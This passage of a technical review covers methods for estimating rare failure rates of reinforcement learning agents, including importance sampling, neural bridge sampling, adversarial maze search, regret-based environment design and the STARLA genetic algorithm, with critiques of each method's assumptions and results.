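The continuation approach works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. For example, a driving agent might slide off sharp bends early in training. By the end it handles bends well, but drives so fast on long straights that it sometimes hits the wall after them. A predictor trained on the log would still select sharp bends for testing. Uesato and colleagues accept that their method is insufficient in such a case, but report that it worked well on both of their tasks. Xu and colleagues' reruns show that the problem is plausible, since many outcomes in their training logs no longer held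 for the finished agents.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Kohli and colleagues warn that adversarial testing often leads developers to overestimate how well a model meets its requirements.

When estimating the failure rate, the most harmful mistake is to classify a dangerous region as safe. Suppose the predictor in the worked example recognises half of the hard starts and classifies the other half as easy. A test of 1,000 episodes then has a 90% chance of containing no failure from the overlooked half, which makes the estimate about half the true rate. If one such failure appears, it raises the estimate to more than five times the true rate. The variance is only 1.6 times lower than that of random sampling, compared with 115 times lower in the original example.

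Most testers in this situation would get no warning, because the failures they did see would all have small weights and the calculated error would look small. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, give an example from a different sampler, the older cross-entropy method. They simulated a controlled pendulum that random pushes could topple left or right, and the method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates of the failure rate averaged 54% below the true value, yet they agreed closely across ten trials.

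Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor had good coverage, since overlooking an important kind of failure would have made their estimates vary wildly. This argument is sound for their experiments because they could compare the estimates with true rates from millions of random episodes, but a tester who needs importance sampling will usually not have those episodes.

The method has some protection against a predictor that misses failures. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate danger, which wastes episodes but does not hide failures. For Humanoid, the predictor finds the 32 most similar starts in the log and calculates the share that led to falls, giving closer matches more weight. If none is very similar, a learned constant pulls the prediction towards one half, so the sampler treats unfamiliar poses as dangerous and tests them. The tester can also run random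 sampling alongside the guided estimator and use the random-sampling result if it includes several failures. In the worst case, this takes twice as many episodes as random sampling alone.

Like random sampling, guided sampling depends on knowing the right distribution. Both select from configurations that the generator produces, so every failure they find occurs in a situation the agent was meant to handle, but they cannot reveal a danger outside the generator's range. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) shows how a small change in the distribution can introduce failures. Other researchers had proved that a neural-network controller for MountainCar, a task in which a car has to climb a hill, would reach its reward target from every starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues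 gave the car a small random starting speed, and the controller missed its target in about 1.6 of every 100,000 episodes.

### Samplers that use a graded score

Statisticians had methods for estimating rare events long before deep reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues did not test any because they expected such methods to work badly when each episode returns only "failed" or "passed".

The cross-entropy method runs a batch of random configurations, selects those that came closest to failure, and fits a new proposal distribution to them. The next batch is drawn from that distribution and comes closer to failure, and after several rounds many episodes fail. If the only signal is whether an episode failed, the method cannot rank the passing episodes, so it cannot improve its proposal until some episodes fail. Uesato and colleagues estimated that this would take well over 300,000 episodes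 for their humanoid.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that the cross-entropy method needs a graded output. But this objection depends on how the tester defines the signal. The tester could have used the lowest head height in an episode as a graded score for Humanoid, and the smallest distance to a wall for Driving. The paper does not try these scores, so it is unclear whether they would have led a search towards the rare failures.

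Neural bridge sampling, the method of Sinha and colleagues, uses a graded safety score to estimate the rate of rare failures. It divides one very unlikely event into a series of likelier ones. For example, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is the product of five probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to measure. The method starts with random configurations and repeatedly uses the slope of the score to shift them towards lower safety. At each stage it estimates how much less likely the new group is than the previous one, then it multiplies these ratios to get the failure rate. Neural networks transform neighbouring groups so that they overlap more, which makes each ratio more accurate.

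The advantage over random sampling grows as failures become rarer. If the failure rate drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, random sampling needs 100 times as many simulations to reach the same relative error. In theory, the number neural bridge sampling needs grows with the square of the logarithm of the failure rate, so it less than triples over the same range.

Sinha and colleagues tested neural bridge sampling on two published agents for CarRacing, in which the agent drives from images around a track defined by 24 numbers. The agents had almost identical average rewards, 903 and 899. Counting a reward of 150 or less as a failure, the researchers used 2 million random episodes to estimate failure rates of about 25 per million for the first agent and 9.5 per million for the second. Neural bridge sampling could distinguish the agents at such low rewards, which random sampling could not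 do with the same budget. Its estimates were still rough, with typical errors of about 48% and 35%.

A sampler guided by a graded score can still do worse than random sampling. On MountainCar, the starting states that lead to failure form a thin, irregular region, and two simpler samplers that used the same score as neural bridge sampling did worse than random sampling. Neural bridge sampling had a mean-square error 2.5 times lower than random sampling.

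Delecki and colleagues extend graded sampling to disturbances that occur throughout an episode. They note that earlier adaptive methods, including Uesato's, typically handle only a small set of input parameters. A Driving track is described by 12 numbers, whereas their test of an F-16's ground collision avoidance system applies six disturbances at each of 200 time steps, or 1,200 numbers. Their sampler learns which disturbances to apply in each state of the aircraft, so it never has to model all 1,200 at once. With 50,000 samples per trial, its estimates of a failure rate of about 1 in 15,000 were off by 9% on average, compared with 74% for random sampling and 113% for the cross-entropy method.

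### Learning from yes/no outcomes without weaker agents

Some requirements have no natural graded score. Moss and colleagues studied a neural network that detects runways in camera images, which either finds the runway or misses it. They had no log of weaker versions of the network, so they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, directly to the yes/no results. In each round, the method chooses three new tests: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one inside the predicted failure region.

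This method needs far fewer tests than random sampling, but it suits problems with few settings. The runway study varied only two, the angle of approach and the distance. For deterministic systems, the method calculates the failure rate from the model's predictions on a grid of 500 by 500 points. A Driving track is described by 12 numbers, so an equally fine grid would need more than 10³² points. The result also depends on how accurate the model's predictions are, whereas Uesato's estimator runs the real agent for every outcome it counts.

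*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the cross-entropy method can learn from yes/no outcomes if failures are common enough. It applies the method to language models answering school mathematics problems in which the names and numbers vary. The method starts with random problems, keeps those the model gets wrong, and makes their values more likely in the next round. The failures were highly concentrated, and in one type of problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. For the same precision, the method needed up to 156 times fewer problems than random sampling, although many gains were only two- to fivefold and a few were close to nothing.

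The 156-fold gain came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, when a majority vote over 16 attempts decided each answer. With four attempts, the gain on the same problems was only 1.06-fold. Kim and colleagues explain that voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones. Another possible reason follows from the square-root rule. Their method aims for a proposal proportional to the failure probability itself. That is ideal only when each problem always passes or always fails, and voting brings the results closer to that.

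These results limit Uesato's claim without refuting it. Kim and colleagues leave the proposal unchanged after any round with no failures, and they exclude problem types with too few observed failures. Their largest rounds contained 100,000 problems. On the median humanoid, a first round of that size would have a 40% chance of containing no falls, and ten such rounds would take a million episodes. Testers of agents this reliable still need weaker versions of the agent or a graded score. *SCARCE* learns a score from data when no natural one exists. It measures how close a conversation is to making a language model break its safety rules, using the internal activations of a second model that judges safety.

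Later researchers have also kept the failure predictor but trained it on the current agent. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, did this for Go2, a four-legged robot that walks over simulated bumps and hollows. The robot failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes, which was often enough to train the predictor, especially as they labelled the last four time steps before each failure as dangerous and so got several examples from one episode. In about 120,000 guided episodes the original policy failed at least 681 times, compared with about 43 expected under random sampling. To limit the damage from a poor predictor, they mixed a small share of uniformly random choices into the proposal, and Kim and colleagues took a similar precaution. This keeps any single weight from becoming very large, but the tester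 still reaches regions the predictor overlooks only through the random share.

The same team used importance sampling on a physical robot arm that places a banana on a plate. After 50 trials, they estimated that the original policy failed 11% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. Fifty random trials would give a wider interval, about 9 percentage points either way. But the weights were very uneven, so the 50 trials were equivalent to only 12.4 equally weighted ones by a standard formula, (ΣW)²/ΣW². The interval comes from resampling the 50 observed trials, so it cannot account for a heavily weighted failure that did not occur in them.

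*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) also steers importance sampling with failure predictors, and combines several of them. It warns that a predictor usually looks better than it is on its own training data, and uses separate test data to estimate the failure rates that the sampler relies on. He, Tian and colleagues also keep their test trials separate, but they use one predictor to choose both training and test scenarios and to decide when a specialist policy should take over. If that predictor underestimates the risk of failure in a dangerous situation, the robot gets little practice in it and the tester rarely checks it.

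## Searching for mazes that defeat a navigation agent

Random sampling and guided sampling both draw configurations from an existing generator, so neither can find a failure that occurs only in configurations the generator never produces. A tester can avoid this limit by editing the environment directly and keeping the edits that make the agent do worse. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues did this at DeepMind with maze-navigating agents in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2018). The team included Uesato, Kumar and Kohli, who developed guided sampling the same year.

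The agent sees the maze in 3D from a first-person view and has to find a goal. A program generates the mazes, and reinforcement learning agents had recently reached human-level average performance on them. Ruderman and colleagues wanted to know whether particular mazes still defeat the agents.

### Moving the walls

The method is a local search over maze layouts that uses the agent's performance as its fitness function. Kohli and colleagues describe it as derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. A derivative-free search needs only a score for each candidate. This search could not use the slope of the score because a wall is either present or absent.

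A search of this kind has five steps:

1. Generate a set of mazes with the ordinary generator.
2. Run the agent several times on each maze and average the results.
3. Keep the maze on which the agent did worst.
4. Make several copies of it, move some walls in each, and discard any copy that has no route to the goal.
5. Return to step 2 with the copies, and stop when the budget runs out.

With k mazes per round, r runs per maze and t rounds, the search requires k × r × t episodes. For example, 10 mazes, 20 runs and 20 rounds require 4,000 episodes to find one bad maze. At ten seconds per episode, that takes about 11 hours on one machine.

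Running the agent fewer times per maze saves time but makes the search more likely to choose mazes by chance. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of episodes on every maze. If the tester runs it ten times on each of 20 mazes, there is a 77% chance that at least one maze shows three or more failures. The search would favor that maze even though it is no harder than the others. For the same reason, the runs used to choose a maze make it look worse than it is. To estimate its true failure probability, the tester has to run the agent on it again and count only the new episodes.

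### Human-level agents that fail on simple mazes

Ruderman and colleagues found mazes on which agents that performed impressively on average failed to find the goal, and some of these mazes were surprisingly simple. According to Kohli and colleagues, an agent is unlikely to fail on most mazes but almost certain to fail on a small fraction of them. Random sampling almost never finds one of the mazes in that small fraction.

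An average failure rate cannot show this pattern. Suppose one agent fails 1% of the time on every maze, and another always fails on 1% of mazes and never on the rest. A thousand random episodes, each on a new maze, would contain about ten failures for either agent. The first agent has no bad maze to find, but the second would fail every day if its owner used it in a building laid out like one of its bad mazes. A tester can tell the agents apart with only 100 more episodes by rerunning each of the ten failed mazes ten times. The first agent will pass about 99 of these reruns, and the second will fail all of them.

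The DeepMind researchers also removed walls from the mazes they had found. Removing a wall leaves every existing route open, so it cannot lengthen the shortest route to the goal. The failure probability stayed high in these simpler mazes, even after the researchers had removed many walls. This is evidence against the explanation that the agents failed just because the search had built very complicated mazes.

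However, removing walls does not make a maze easier for every exploration strategy. A person who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually see the whole maze if all its walls connect. Removing a section can leave part of the wall free-standing, and a person who starts with a hand on that part will circle it forever. A hypothetical agent trained only on mazes with connected walls could learn this strategy, score very well, and then fail in a simpler maze with a free-standing wall because its training mazes never included one.

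### Why different agents fail on the same mazes

Ruderman and colleagues then found that mazes that defeated one agent also defeated others, including agents with significantly different neural network architectures. If the failures came from chance in training, such as the network's random initial weights, a maze optimised against one agent should be no harder than usual for another. The transfer therefore suggests a shared cause, and the obvious candidate is the training mazes. If the maze generator rarely or never produces some arrangement of walls, every agent trained on its mazes lacks practice with that arrangement.

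Transfer alone doesn't prove this, because the agents also shared the task and the first-person view. A more direct test is to change the training maps and see whether the failures change. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) did this with robot navigation policies, training some on a single map generator and one on a mixture. The policy trained on sparse maps, which have no walls to form corridors, collided in 96.7% of its maze runs, and one trained on maps with corridors at irregular angles collided in 29.0%. The policy trained on the mixture succeeded in 76.7% of maze runs, slightly more than the 75.1% of the policy trained only on mazes. It also had the highest average success rate across all the generators, at 91.5%.

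The training maps therefore strongly affect where a policy fails, but the maze specialist still failed in about a quarter of its runs even on the kind of map it had trained on.

A gap in the training maps can also teach an agent the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe how a substitute goal can lead to much the same behaviour as the intended one in training, but to different behaviour in new environments. Suppose the goal in every training maze is far from the start. An agent that has learned to get as far away as possible will do well on all of them, but will walk past a goal in the next room. A very simple maze with the goal near the start would reveal this mistake, while a more complicated maze with a distant goal would not.

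If failures transfer between agents, a tester can reuse them. In the example above, finding a bad maze took 4,000 episodes, while checking a new agent on it takes perhaps 20. A customer with only black-box access to a supplier's agent could run a collection of such mazes in an afternoon.

But the collection would miss weaknesses that only the new agent has. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) diagnosed DD-PPO and Uni-NaVid, two agents that search houses for a target object, and measured how much each weakness lowered the success rate.

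| Agent | Situation in which it does worse | Drop in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | The target is visible from few places in its room | 28.5 |
| DD-PPO | The target is not visible from a doorway of a room with poor visibility | 22.5 |
| Uni-NaVid | Most of the shortest route passes before the target comes into view | 37.3 |
| Uni-NaVid | The shortest route goes through many rooms | 34.8 |

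DD-PPO has trouble spotting the target once it reaches the right room, whereas Uni-NaVid has trouble reaching the room. A set of houses built to defeat DD-PPO might therefore put the target behind furniture in the first room, which would not test Uni-NaVid's main weakness. These results limit how far failures transfer between agents, but they are consistent with some transfer, because two agents can share a weakness even if it is not among the worst for both.

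### Mazes that the training generator could not produce

Biagiola and Tonella object that the maze search generates out-of-distribution configurations, meaning mazes that could not have occurred in training. Their own search uses only configurations within the training limits, so the agent had the chance to learn to avoid any failure it finds.

The objection is decisive if the tester wants to know the failure rate on the generator's mazes. Importance sampling would give zero weight to a maze the generator never produces, so finding such mazes would not change the estimate. The tester also cannot rank these failures by how likely they are, which makes it hard to decide which to fix first.

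The objection that these mazes fall outside the training distribution is much weaker if the generator only stands in for the places where the agent will work. Developers use generated mazes in the hope that the agent will learn to find its way around in general, and the kinds of maze the generator tends to produce depend on arbitrary choices somebody made when writing the program. Ruderman and colleagues present the failures they found as evidence about generalisation, and for that purpose a maze outside the training distribution is a better test than one inside it.

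Such a test still has to be fair. An agent might reasonably fail in a maze with invisible walls or one too long to finish in time, so the test should use a small maze with an open route to the goal. The walls, goal and controls are the same as before, and only the maze's layout is new. Training on generated mazes should teach an agent to handle new layouts, and people assume it can when they hear that it navigates at human level.

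A tester can respect both positions by reporting failures inside and outside the training distribution separately. Those inside it count towards the failure rate. The developer can use those outside it to decide what to add to the generator, but they should count as failures in use only if the agent could meet something like them.

### The cost of running the agent at every step

Biagiola and Tonella also object that the maze search has to run the agent on every candidate, which they say takes too much computation in environments more complex than mazes. They instead score candidates with a failure predictor and run the agent only on those most likely to make it fail.

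The example search runs 4,000 episodes, 80 times the 50 tests that Xu and colleagues allow each method. On the household-robot simulator described earlier, 4,000 one-minute episodes would take a high-end GPU more than three days. Extra machines can run all the episodes within a round at once, but each round needs the results of the previous one, so 20 rounds of one-minute episodes still take at least 20 minutes.

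Fast parallel simulators do little to weaken the objection here, because a maze agent with a first-person view needs camera images.

Because the maze search runs the real agent, it also avoids the blind spots of a failure predictor and can use the agent's performance to guide its search into unfamiliar layouts.

### Searching a compressed description of the environment

Moving one wall at a time is a slow way to explore. A 16-by-16 grid in which each cell is either wall or floor has 2²⁵⁶ possible layouts, about 10⁷⁷. Even testing every single-cell change to one maze, with ten runs each, would take 2,560 episodes.

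Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reduced the number of settings to search. They trained a variational autoencoder on environments from a handcrafted generator. This neural network compresses each environment into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it from them. An optimiser then varied the numbers, and the network turned each new list into a complete environment to test the agent in. Changing one number can reshape a whole racetrack coherently. Because the network learned from the generator's output, its environments should also resemble ordinary ones more than randomly edited environments do, but the resemblance breaks down if the optimiser pushes the numbers to sufficiently unusual values.

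One task was a racing game in which an episode ends early if the agent leaves the track. The search found a rare track with many sharp, unexpected corners, on which the agent consistently crashed and earned a reward of 0.13. On its best track, which was roughly rectangular, the agent earned 0.99.

Everett and colleagues then trained new agents only on tracks with a crash rate above 0.5. The new agents had a crash rate of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the original agents, but their reward was 5% lower because they drove more slowly. Since the task and controls were the same, this supports the view that the original crashes came partly from a lack of practice.

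### Measuring the gap to what was achievable

In a second task, four agents harvest resources that grow back faster when other resources are nearby. The search reduced the agents' average reward from 0.61 to 0.05 by spreading the resources out, so that none received the growth bonus. We learn much less about the agents from this result than from the crashes, because even perfect agents would harvest little in a world where resources barely grow back.

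Any search that simply minimises reward has this problem, and in a maze it would be most successful if it walled off the goal. A better fitness function is regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent earned:

regret(x, π) = V*(x) − V(x, π),

where V*(x) is the expected reward of the best possible policy on environment x and V(x, π) is that of the agent's policy π.

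In the maze task from *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022), an agent that reaches the goal within the 648-step limit earns 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the limit it used. The mazes in the table are invented examples.

| Maze | Best achievable reward | Agent's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The shortest route takes 150 steps and the agent takes 500 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
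| The shortest route takes 20 steps and the agent never arrives | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |

A search for low reward ranks the impossible maze and the very easy one equally, because the agent gets no reward on either. Ranking by regret puts the easy maze first and the impossible one last, which is the order a tester wants.

In Google Research's *PAIRED*, a program called the adversary designs training mazes that maximise the agent's regret, which amounts to looking for easy mazes that the agent fails. Once the agent has learned to solve those, the adversary has to find slightly harder ones, so the mazes get steadily longer but remain solvable. To stop agents from learning the wrong goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret over all environments is as small as possible. An agent that ignores a goal in the next room has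 very high regret in that maze, even if such mazes are rare.

V* is hard to find. An ordinary route-finding program can compute the shortest path through a maze, but it has a map. The agents in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* see only the 5 by 5 cells around them and have to explore, so regret measured against the shortest path penalizes them for wrong turns that no agent with that view could have avoided.

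*PAIRED* instead estimates regret by comparing the agent with a second agent that learns in the same environments. This is fairer, but it can miss failures that transfer between agents. If the second agent learned from the same mazes, it may well fail on the same simple maze. Both would then earn nothing, the estimated regret would be zero, and the search would discard a maze that exposes a failure. A tester who uses a second agent should therefore train it on different mazes, and can use the route-finding program to check any maze that both agents fail.

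### Collecting many different mazes

Hill climbing ends with one maze, and repeating it may find the same weakness again. Quality-diversity search aims to collect varied mazes. The tester chooses a few features that describe a maze, such as the number of walls and the length of the agent's path, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the highest-scoring maze found so far with those features. The search repeatedly picks a maze from the grid, mutates it, and puts the new maze in its matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring maze. A maze with few walls therefore doesn't compete with one that has many, and simple failures are kept even if complicated mazes score higher.

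Filling a grid takes many more runs than a single hill climb. If the search tries 10,000 mazes with 20 runs each, it needs 200,000 episodes, or 23 days at ten seconds per episode. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* reduces the number of runs with a neural network that predicts how the agent will behave in a given maze. The search uses these predictions to fill a provisional grid. It then runs the real agent on mazes from that grid and uses the results to fill the final grid and retrain the network. Retraining matters because the search tends to select mazes that the network wrongly rates highly, and the real runs on those mazes correct the errors. If only 500 of the 10,000 mazes reached the real agent, the search would need 10,000 episodes, or 28 hours.

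The maze agents in that work were trained with ACCEL, an earlier method that trains agents on increasingly complex environments. Their performance varied so much between training runs that the researchers evaluated agents from four random seeds on three standard test mazes. A grid of failures collected from one agent may therefore be a poor guide to the failures of another trained by the same method with a different seed.

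Samvelyan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) have since searched for varied failures in a much larger task, simulated football with eleven players on each side. Their method, MADRID, generated diverse, difficult situations for TiZero, which was then the strongest agent for the game and had trained for 45 days on a large distributed system. These situations exposed serious shortcomings in TiZero's tactical decisions.

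## Evolving and searching the agent's trajectories

Guided sampling and maze search choose how an episode begins and leave the rest to the agent. A tester can also search over the episode itself, by cutting recorded episodes apart and joining the pieces in new ways. Zolfagharian and colleagues do this with a genetic algorithm that they call STARLA. Its candidates are whole episodes:

e = [(s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ)],

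where aᵢ is the action the agent takes in state sᵢ. Joining two recorded episodes requires no simulation, so the search can build thousands of candidates cheaply and run the agent only on the promising ones. The difficulty is that the agent might never produce a joined episode.

### Scoring an episode

STARLA has three fitness functions and tries to minimise all of them. One is the episode's total reward:

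f₁(e) = Σ rᵢ.

Searching for low-reward episodes helps if the reward falls as the agent gets closer to danger, as when a driving agent loses points for approaching other cars. Cart-Pole has no such penalty. The agent earns one point for every step it keeps the pole up, so a low total only means the episode was short. Zolfagharian and colleagues do not count a fallen pole as a failure, but it can also end an episode early, so the reward objective partly favours the wrong episodes on this task.

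Another objective uses a classifier's estimate of the probability that the episode contains a functional fault:

f₂(e) = 1 − P(fault | e).

The classifier is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees to give the probability. It can help where dangerous behaviour, such as driving recklessly fast on a highway, earns a high reward.

The remaining objective measures how certain the agent was about its actions:

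f₃(e) = average over all steps of [P(aᵢ | sᵢ) − P(bᵢ | sᵢ)],

where bᵢ is the action with the second-highest probability. If the agent prefers left to right by 55% to 45%, the gap at that step is 0.1. A small gap means that a slight change to the state could reverse the decision, which makes the episode a good candidate for mutation. Averaging hides isolated close calls, though. An episode with a gap of 0 at one step and 0.9 at the other 199 still averages almost 0.9. Zolfagharian and colleagues treat this objective as satisfied below 0.04, which requires an agent that is close to indifferent almost all the way through.

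### Grouping states by the agent's action values

The Cart-Pole data contain about 250,000 different states, far too many for the forest to learn about individually. STARLA therefore groups them by their Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s and then continuing to the end of the episode. Two states belong to the same group, or abstract state, if for every action a

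⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This sorts the Q-values into buckets of width d. The four Cart-Pole states below are invented.

| State | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Buckets if d = 1 | Buckets if d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.3 | 40.2 | 42, 41 | 9, 9 |
| B | 41.9 | 40.7 | 42, 41 | 9, 9 |
| C | 42.1 | 40.7 | 43, 41 | 9, 9 |
| D | 40.6 | 41.8 | 41, 42 | 9, 9 |

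With d = 1, A and B form a group. C is closer to B than A is, but falls on the other side of a bucket boundary. With d = 5, all four states form one group, even though the agent moves left in A, B and C and right in D. Buckets therefore do not guarantee that the agent selects the same action in every state of a group, although Zolfagharian and colleagues write that it does. Exactly equal Q-values would guarantee it. Even with d = 1, a state with values 41.3 and 41.2 shares a group with one whose values are 41.2 and 41.3.

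STARLA gives the classifier each episode as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every group the episode passes through. The list doesn't record the order of the visits. When the search joins parts of two episodes, it may only cut them at states that belong to the same group.

Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest for Cart-Pole on 1,500 random episodes of the finished agent and 611 episodes from its training. Since old training episodes may no longer match the agent's behaviour, the team made each one's chance of entering the sample proportional to its position in the log. The last of 100 episodes would be 100 times as likely to enter as the first. This reduces but does not remove the problem of outdated outcomes that Xu and colleagues later measured.

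They trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest.

| Bucket width d | Cart-Pole: groups | Cart-Pole: accuracy | Mountain Car: groups | Mountain Car: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% | 256,826 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% | 160,142 | 88% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% | 59,169 | 99% |
| 5 | 134 | 84% | 19,019 | 99% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% | 890 | 99% |
| 500 | not tested | not tested | 93 | 99% |

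With the narrowest buckets, the forest did no better than a program that always predicted "no fault", which would be right for about 65% of the Cart-Pole episodes and 80% of the Mountain Car episodes. Very wide buckets merge safe and dangerous states. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose d = 1 for Cart-Pole and d = 500 for Mountain Car.

A Mountain Car episode lasts at most 200 steps and loses one point per step, with a penalty of 200 for crossing the left border, so no return can fall below −400. A bucket width of 500 is therefore odd, since accurate Q-values would put every state in one group, yet there were 93. The network's Q-values must have been far outside the range of possible returns. They can still separate safe episodes from faulty ones, but they don't reliably predict reward.

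The 97% and 99% are also easier to achieve than they look, because the random forest receives the complete episode, including the steps just before the failure. A failure predictor of the kind that Uesato and colleagues use receives only the starting configuration. A follow-up paper, *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), showed that the same combination of groups and random forest can also predict failures during an episode, using only the states visited so far. In 1,000 Cart-Pole episodes, the monitor predicted all 99 failures, on average 104 steps in advance, and raised 11 false alarms. It did less well in highway driving, where it predicted 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings were wrong.

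### Crossover, mutation and selection

The search starts with 1,500 random episodes and runs for at most ten generations. Crossover, which it applies with a probability of 75%, works as follows:

1. Choose a parent episode, favouring the fittest.
2. Pick a random step in it.
3. Look for another episode that passes through the same group of states. If there is none, start again.
4. Swap everything from the matching states onwards, which gives two children.

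Suppose the cart stays on the track for 200 steps in one episode and leaves it at step 90 in another. Step 40 of the successful episode and step 60 of the failed one belong to the same group. One child consists of the first 39 steps of the successful episode followed by steps 60 to 90 of the failed one, so it lasts 70 steps and ends with the cart off the track.

In both of Zolfagharian's tasks, a failure ends the episode, so a child produced by crossover can contain a failure only if the parent that supplied its ending had failed. Crossover can therefore create new ways to reach known failures, but not new kinds of ending.

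Mutation picks a random step in a trajectory, slightly changes the state there, and runs the agent from that point in the simulator. On Cart-Pole, the change might shift the cart or tilt the pole a little. For an agent that uses camera images, it could alter the brightness or add small black rectangles that imitate dust on the lens. STARLA uses mutation sparingly because each one requires a simulator run.

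STARLA selects episodes with MOSA, an algorithm from software testing. MOSA gives the top rank to the best episode on each objective and orders the rest by dominance. This suits a search aimed more at extreme cases than at good compromises. An archive stores every episode that satisfies at least one objective, which for Cart-Pole means a total reward below 70, an estimated fault probability above 95%, or an average certainty below 0.04. An episode can therefore enter the archive even if the classifier gives it a low fault probability.

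### Whether a spliced episode can really happen

Two states with similar Q-values may be physically different. If states with the cart one unit left and one unit right of centre fall in the same group, a child that joins them contains a two-unit jump. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats similar Q-values as one criterion for grouping states and similar rewards and transitions as another, and proves that either kind of grouping can preserve near-optimal behaviour. A splice, however, requires both states to lead to the same next states, and only the criterion based on transitions addresses this.

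Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping does not guarantee valid episodes. They examined the groups that appeared in their failure rules and found little variation in position, velocity or pole angle within each. They also rerun every episode in the final archive:

1. Put the simulator in the episode's starting state and let the agent act.
2. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, show it the recorded state instead of the real one.
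3. If it now chooses the recorded action, continue. Otherwise, discard the episode.
4. Keep the episode only if it ends in a failure.

The replacement in step 2 is the weak point. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend it by arguing that real sensors are imprecise and that the real and recorded states were usually similar. Where the agent deviated, the cosine distance between them was below 0.25 in 94% of cases on Cart-Pole and 99% on Mountain Car.

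Cosine distance is a poor measure here because it compares only the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. If one cart is at position 1 and another is at position 2, with velocity, pole angle and angular velocity also twice as large, the cosine distance between the two states is 0. Yet the first cart is 1.4 units from the edge of the track and the second only 0.4. In the standard version of Mountain Car, positions range from −1.2 to 0.6 and speeds never exceed 0.07, so position dominates the comparison. A car at −1.1, about to cross the left border, and a car at −0.3, near the bottom of the valley, have a cosine distance of at most about 0.04 whatever their velocities. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence that the states were alike.

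A failure that happens only when the agent receives a false observation is evidence that the agent is sensitive to bad sensors. Zolfagharian and colleagues criticise adversarial perturbation for testing this sensitivity. They say that deviations were infrequent, but do not report how many confirmed failures involved a replaced observation.

The share could be large in these two tasks. The standard versions of Cart-Pole and Mountain Car randomize only the starting state, so a deterministic agent produces the same episode every time it begins from the same state. If the experiments used these versions, a child that started from the same state as a successful parent could only repeat that parent's success, unless a replaced observation changed the agent's actions. Zolfagharian and colleagues assume a stochastic environment, in which one starting state can lead to several outcomes, but they describe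 no added randomness in either task.

A stricter test would rerun each episode from its starting state without replacing anything and count only the failures that recur. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues also point out in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a search done without running the agent has to validate its results against the agent afterwards.

### Results on Cart-Pole and Mountain Car

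Zolfagharian and colleagues trained a Cart-Pole agent that kept the pole up for an average of 124 out of 200 steps, on a track that ends 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth in a valley until it can climb the right-hand hill. They changed this task so that crossing the left border counted as a failure. They ran STARLA 20 times on each task and compared it with 100 equally large samples of random episodes.

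| Average per run | Cart-Pole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Generated episodes run after the search | 5,313 | 2,809 |
| Mutated episodes run during the search | 128 | 139 |
| Total budget, if the initial episodes are free | 5,441 | 2,948 |
| Failures found by STARLA | 2,367 | 466 |
| Failures found by random testing | 1,789 | 390 |
| Total budget, including 1,500 initial episodes | 6,941 | 4,448 |
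| Failures found by STARLA | 2,861 | 657 |
| Failures found by random testing | 2,291 | 591 |

STARLA found 32% more failures than random testing on Cart-Pole and 19% more on Mountain Car when the initial episodes did not count towards the budget. When they did count, the differences fell to 25% and 11%. All four differences are statistically significant, but they are small compared with the reductions that Uesato and colleagues achieved on much more reliable agents.

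On Mountain Car, at most one in six of the generated episodes ended in a confirmed failure, even though the classifier was 99% accurate on recorded episodes. Some of the generated episodes had entered the archive for low reward or low certainty, and splicing also produces combinations unlike anything in the classifier's training data. New runs of the agent contained states from groups absent from that data, on average 209 on Cart-Pole and eight on Mountain Car, and the classifier has no input for them.

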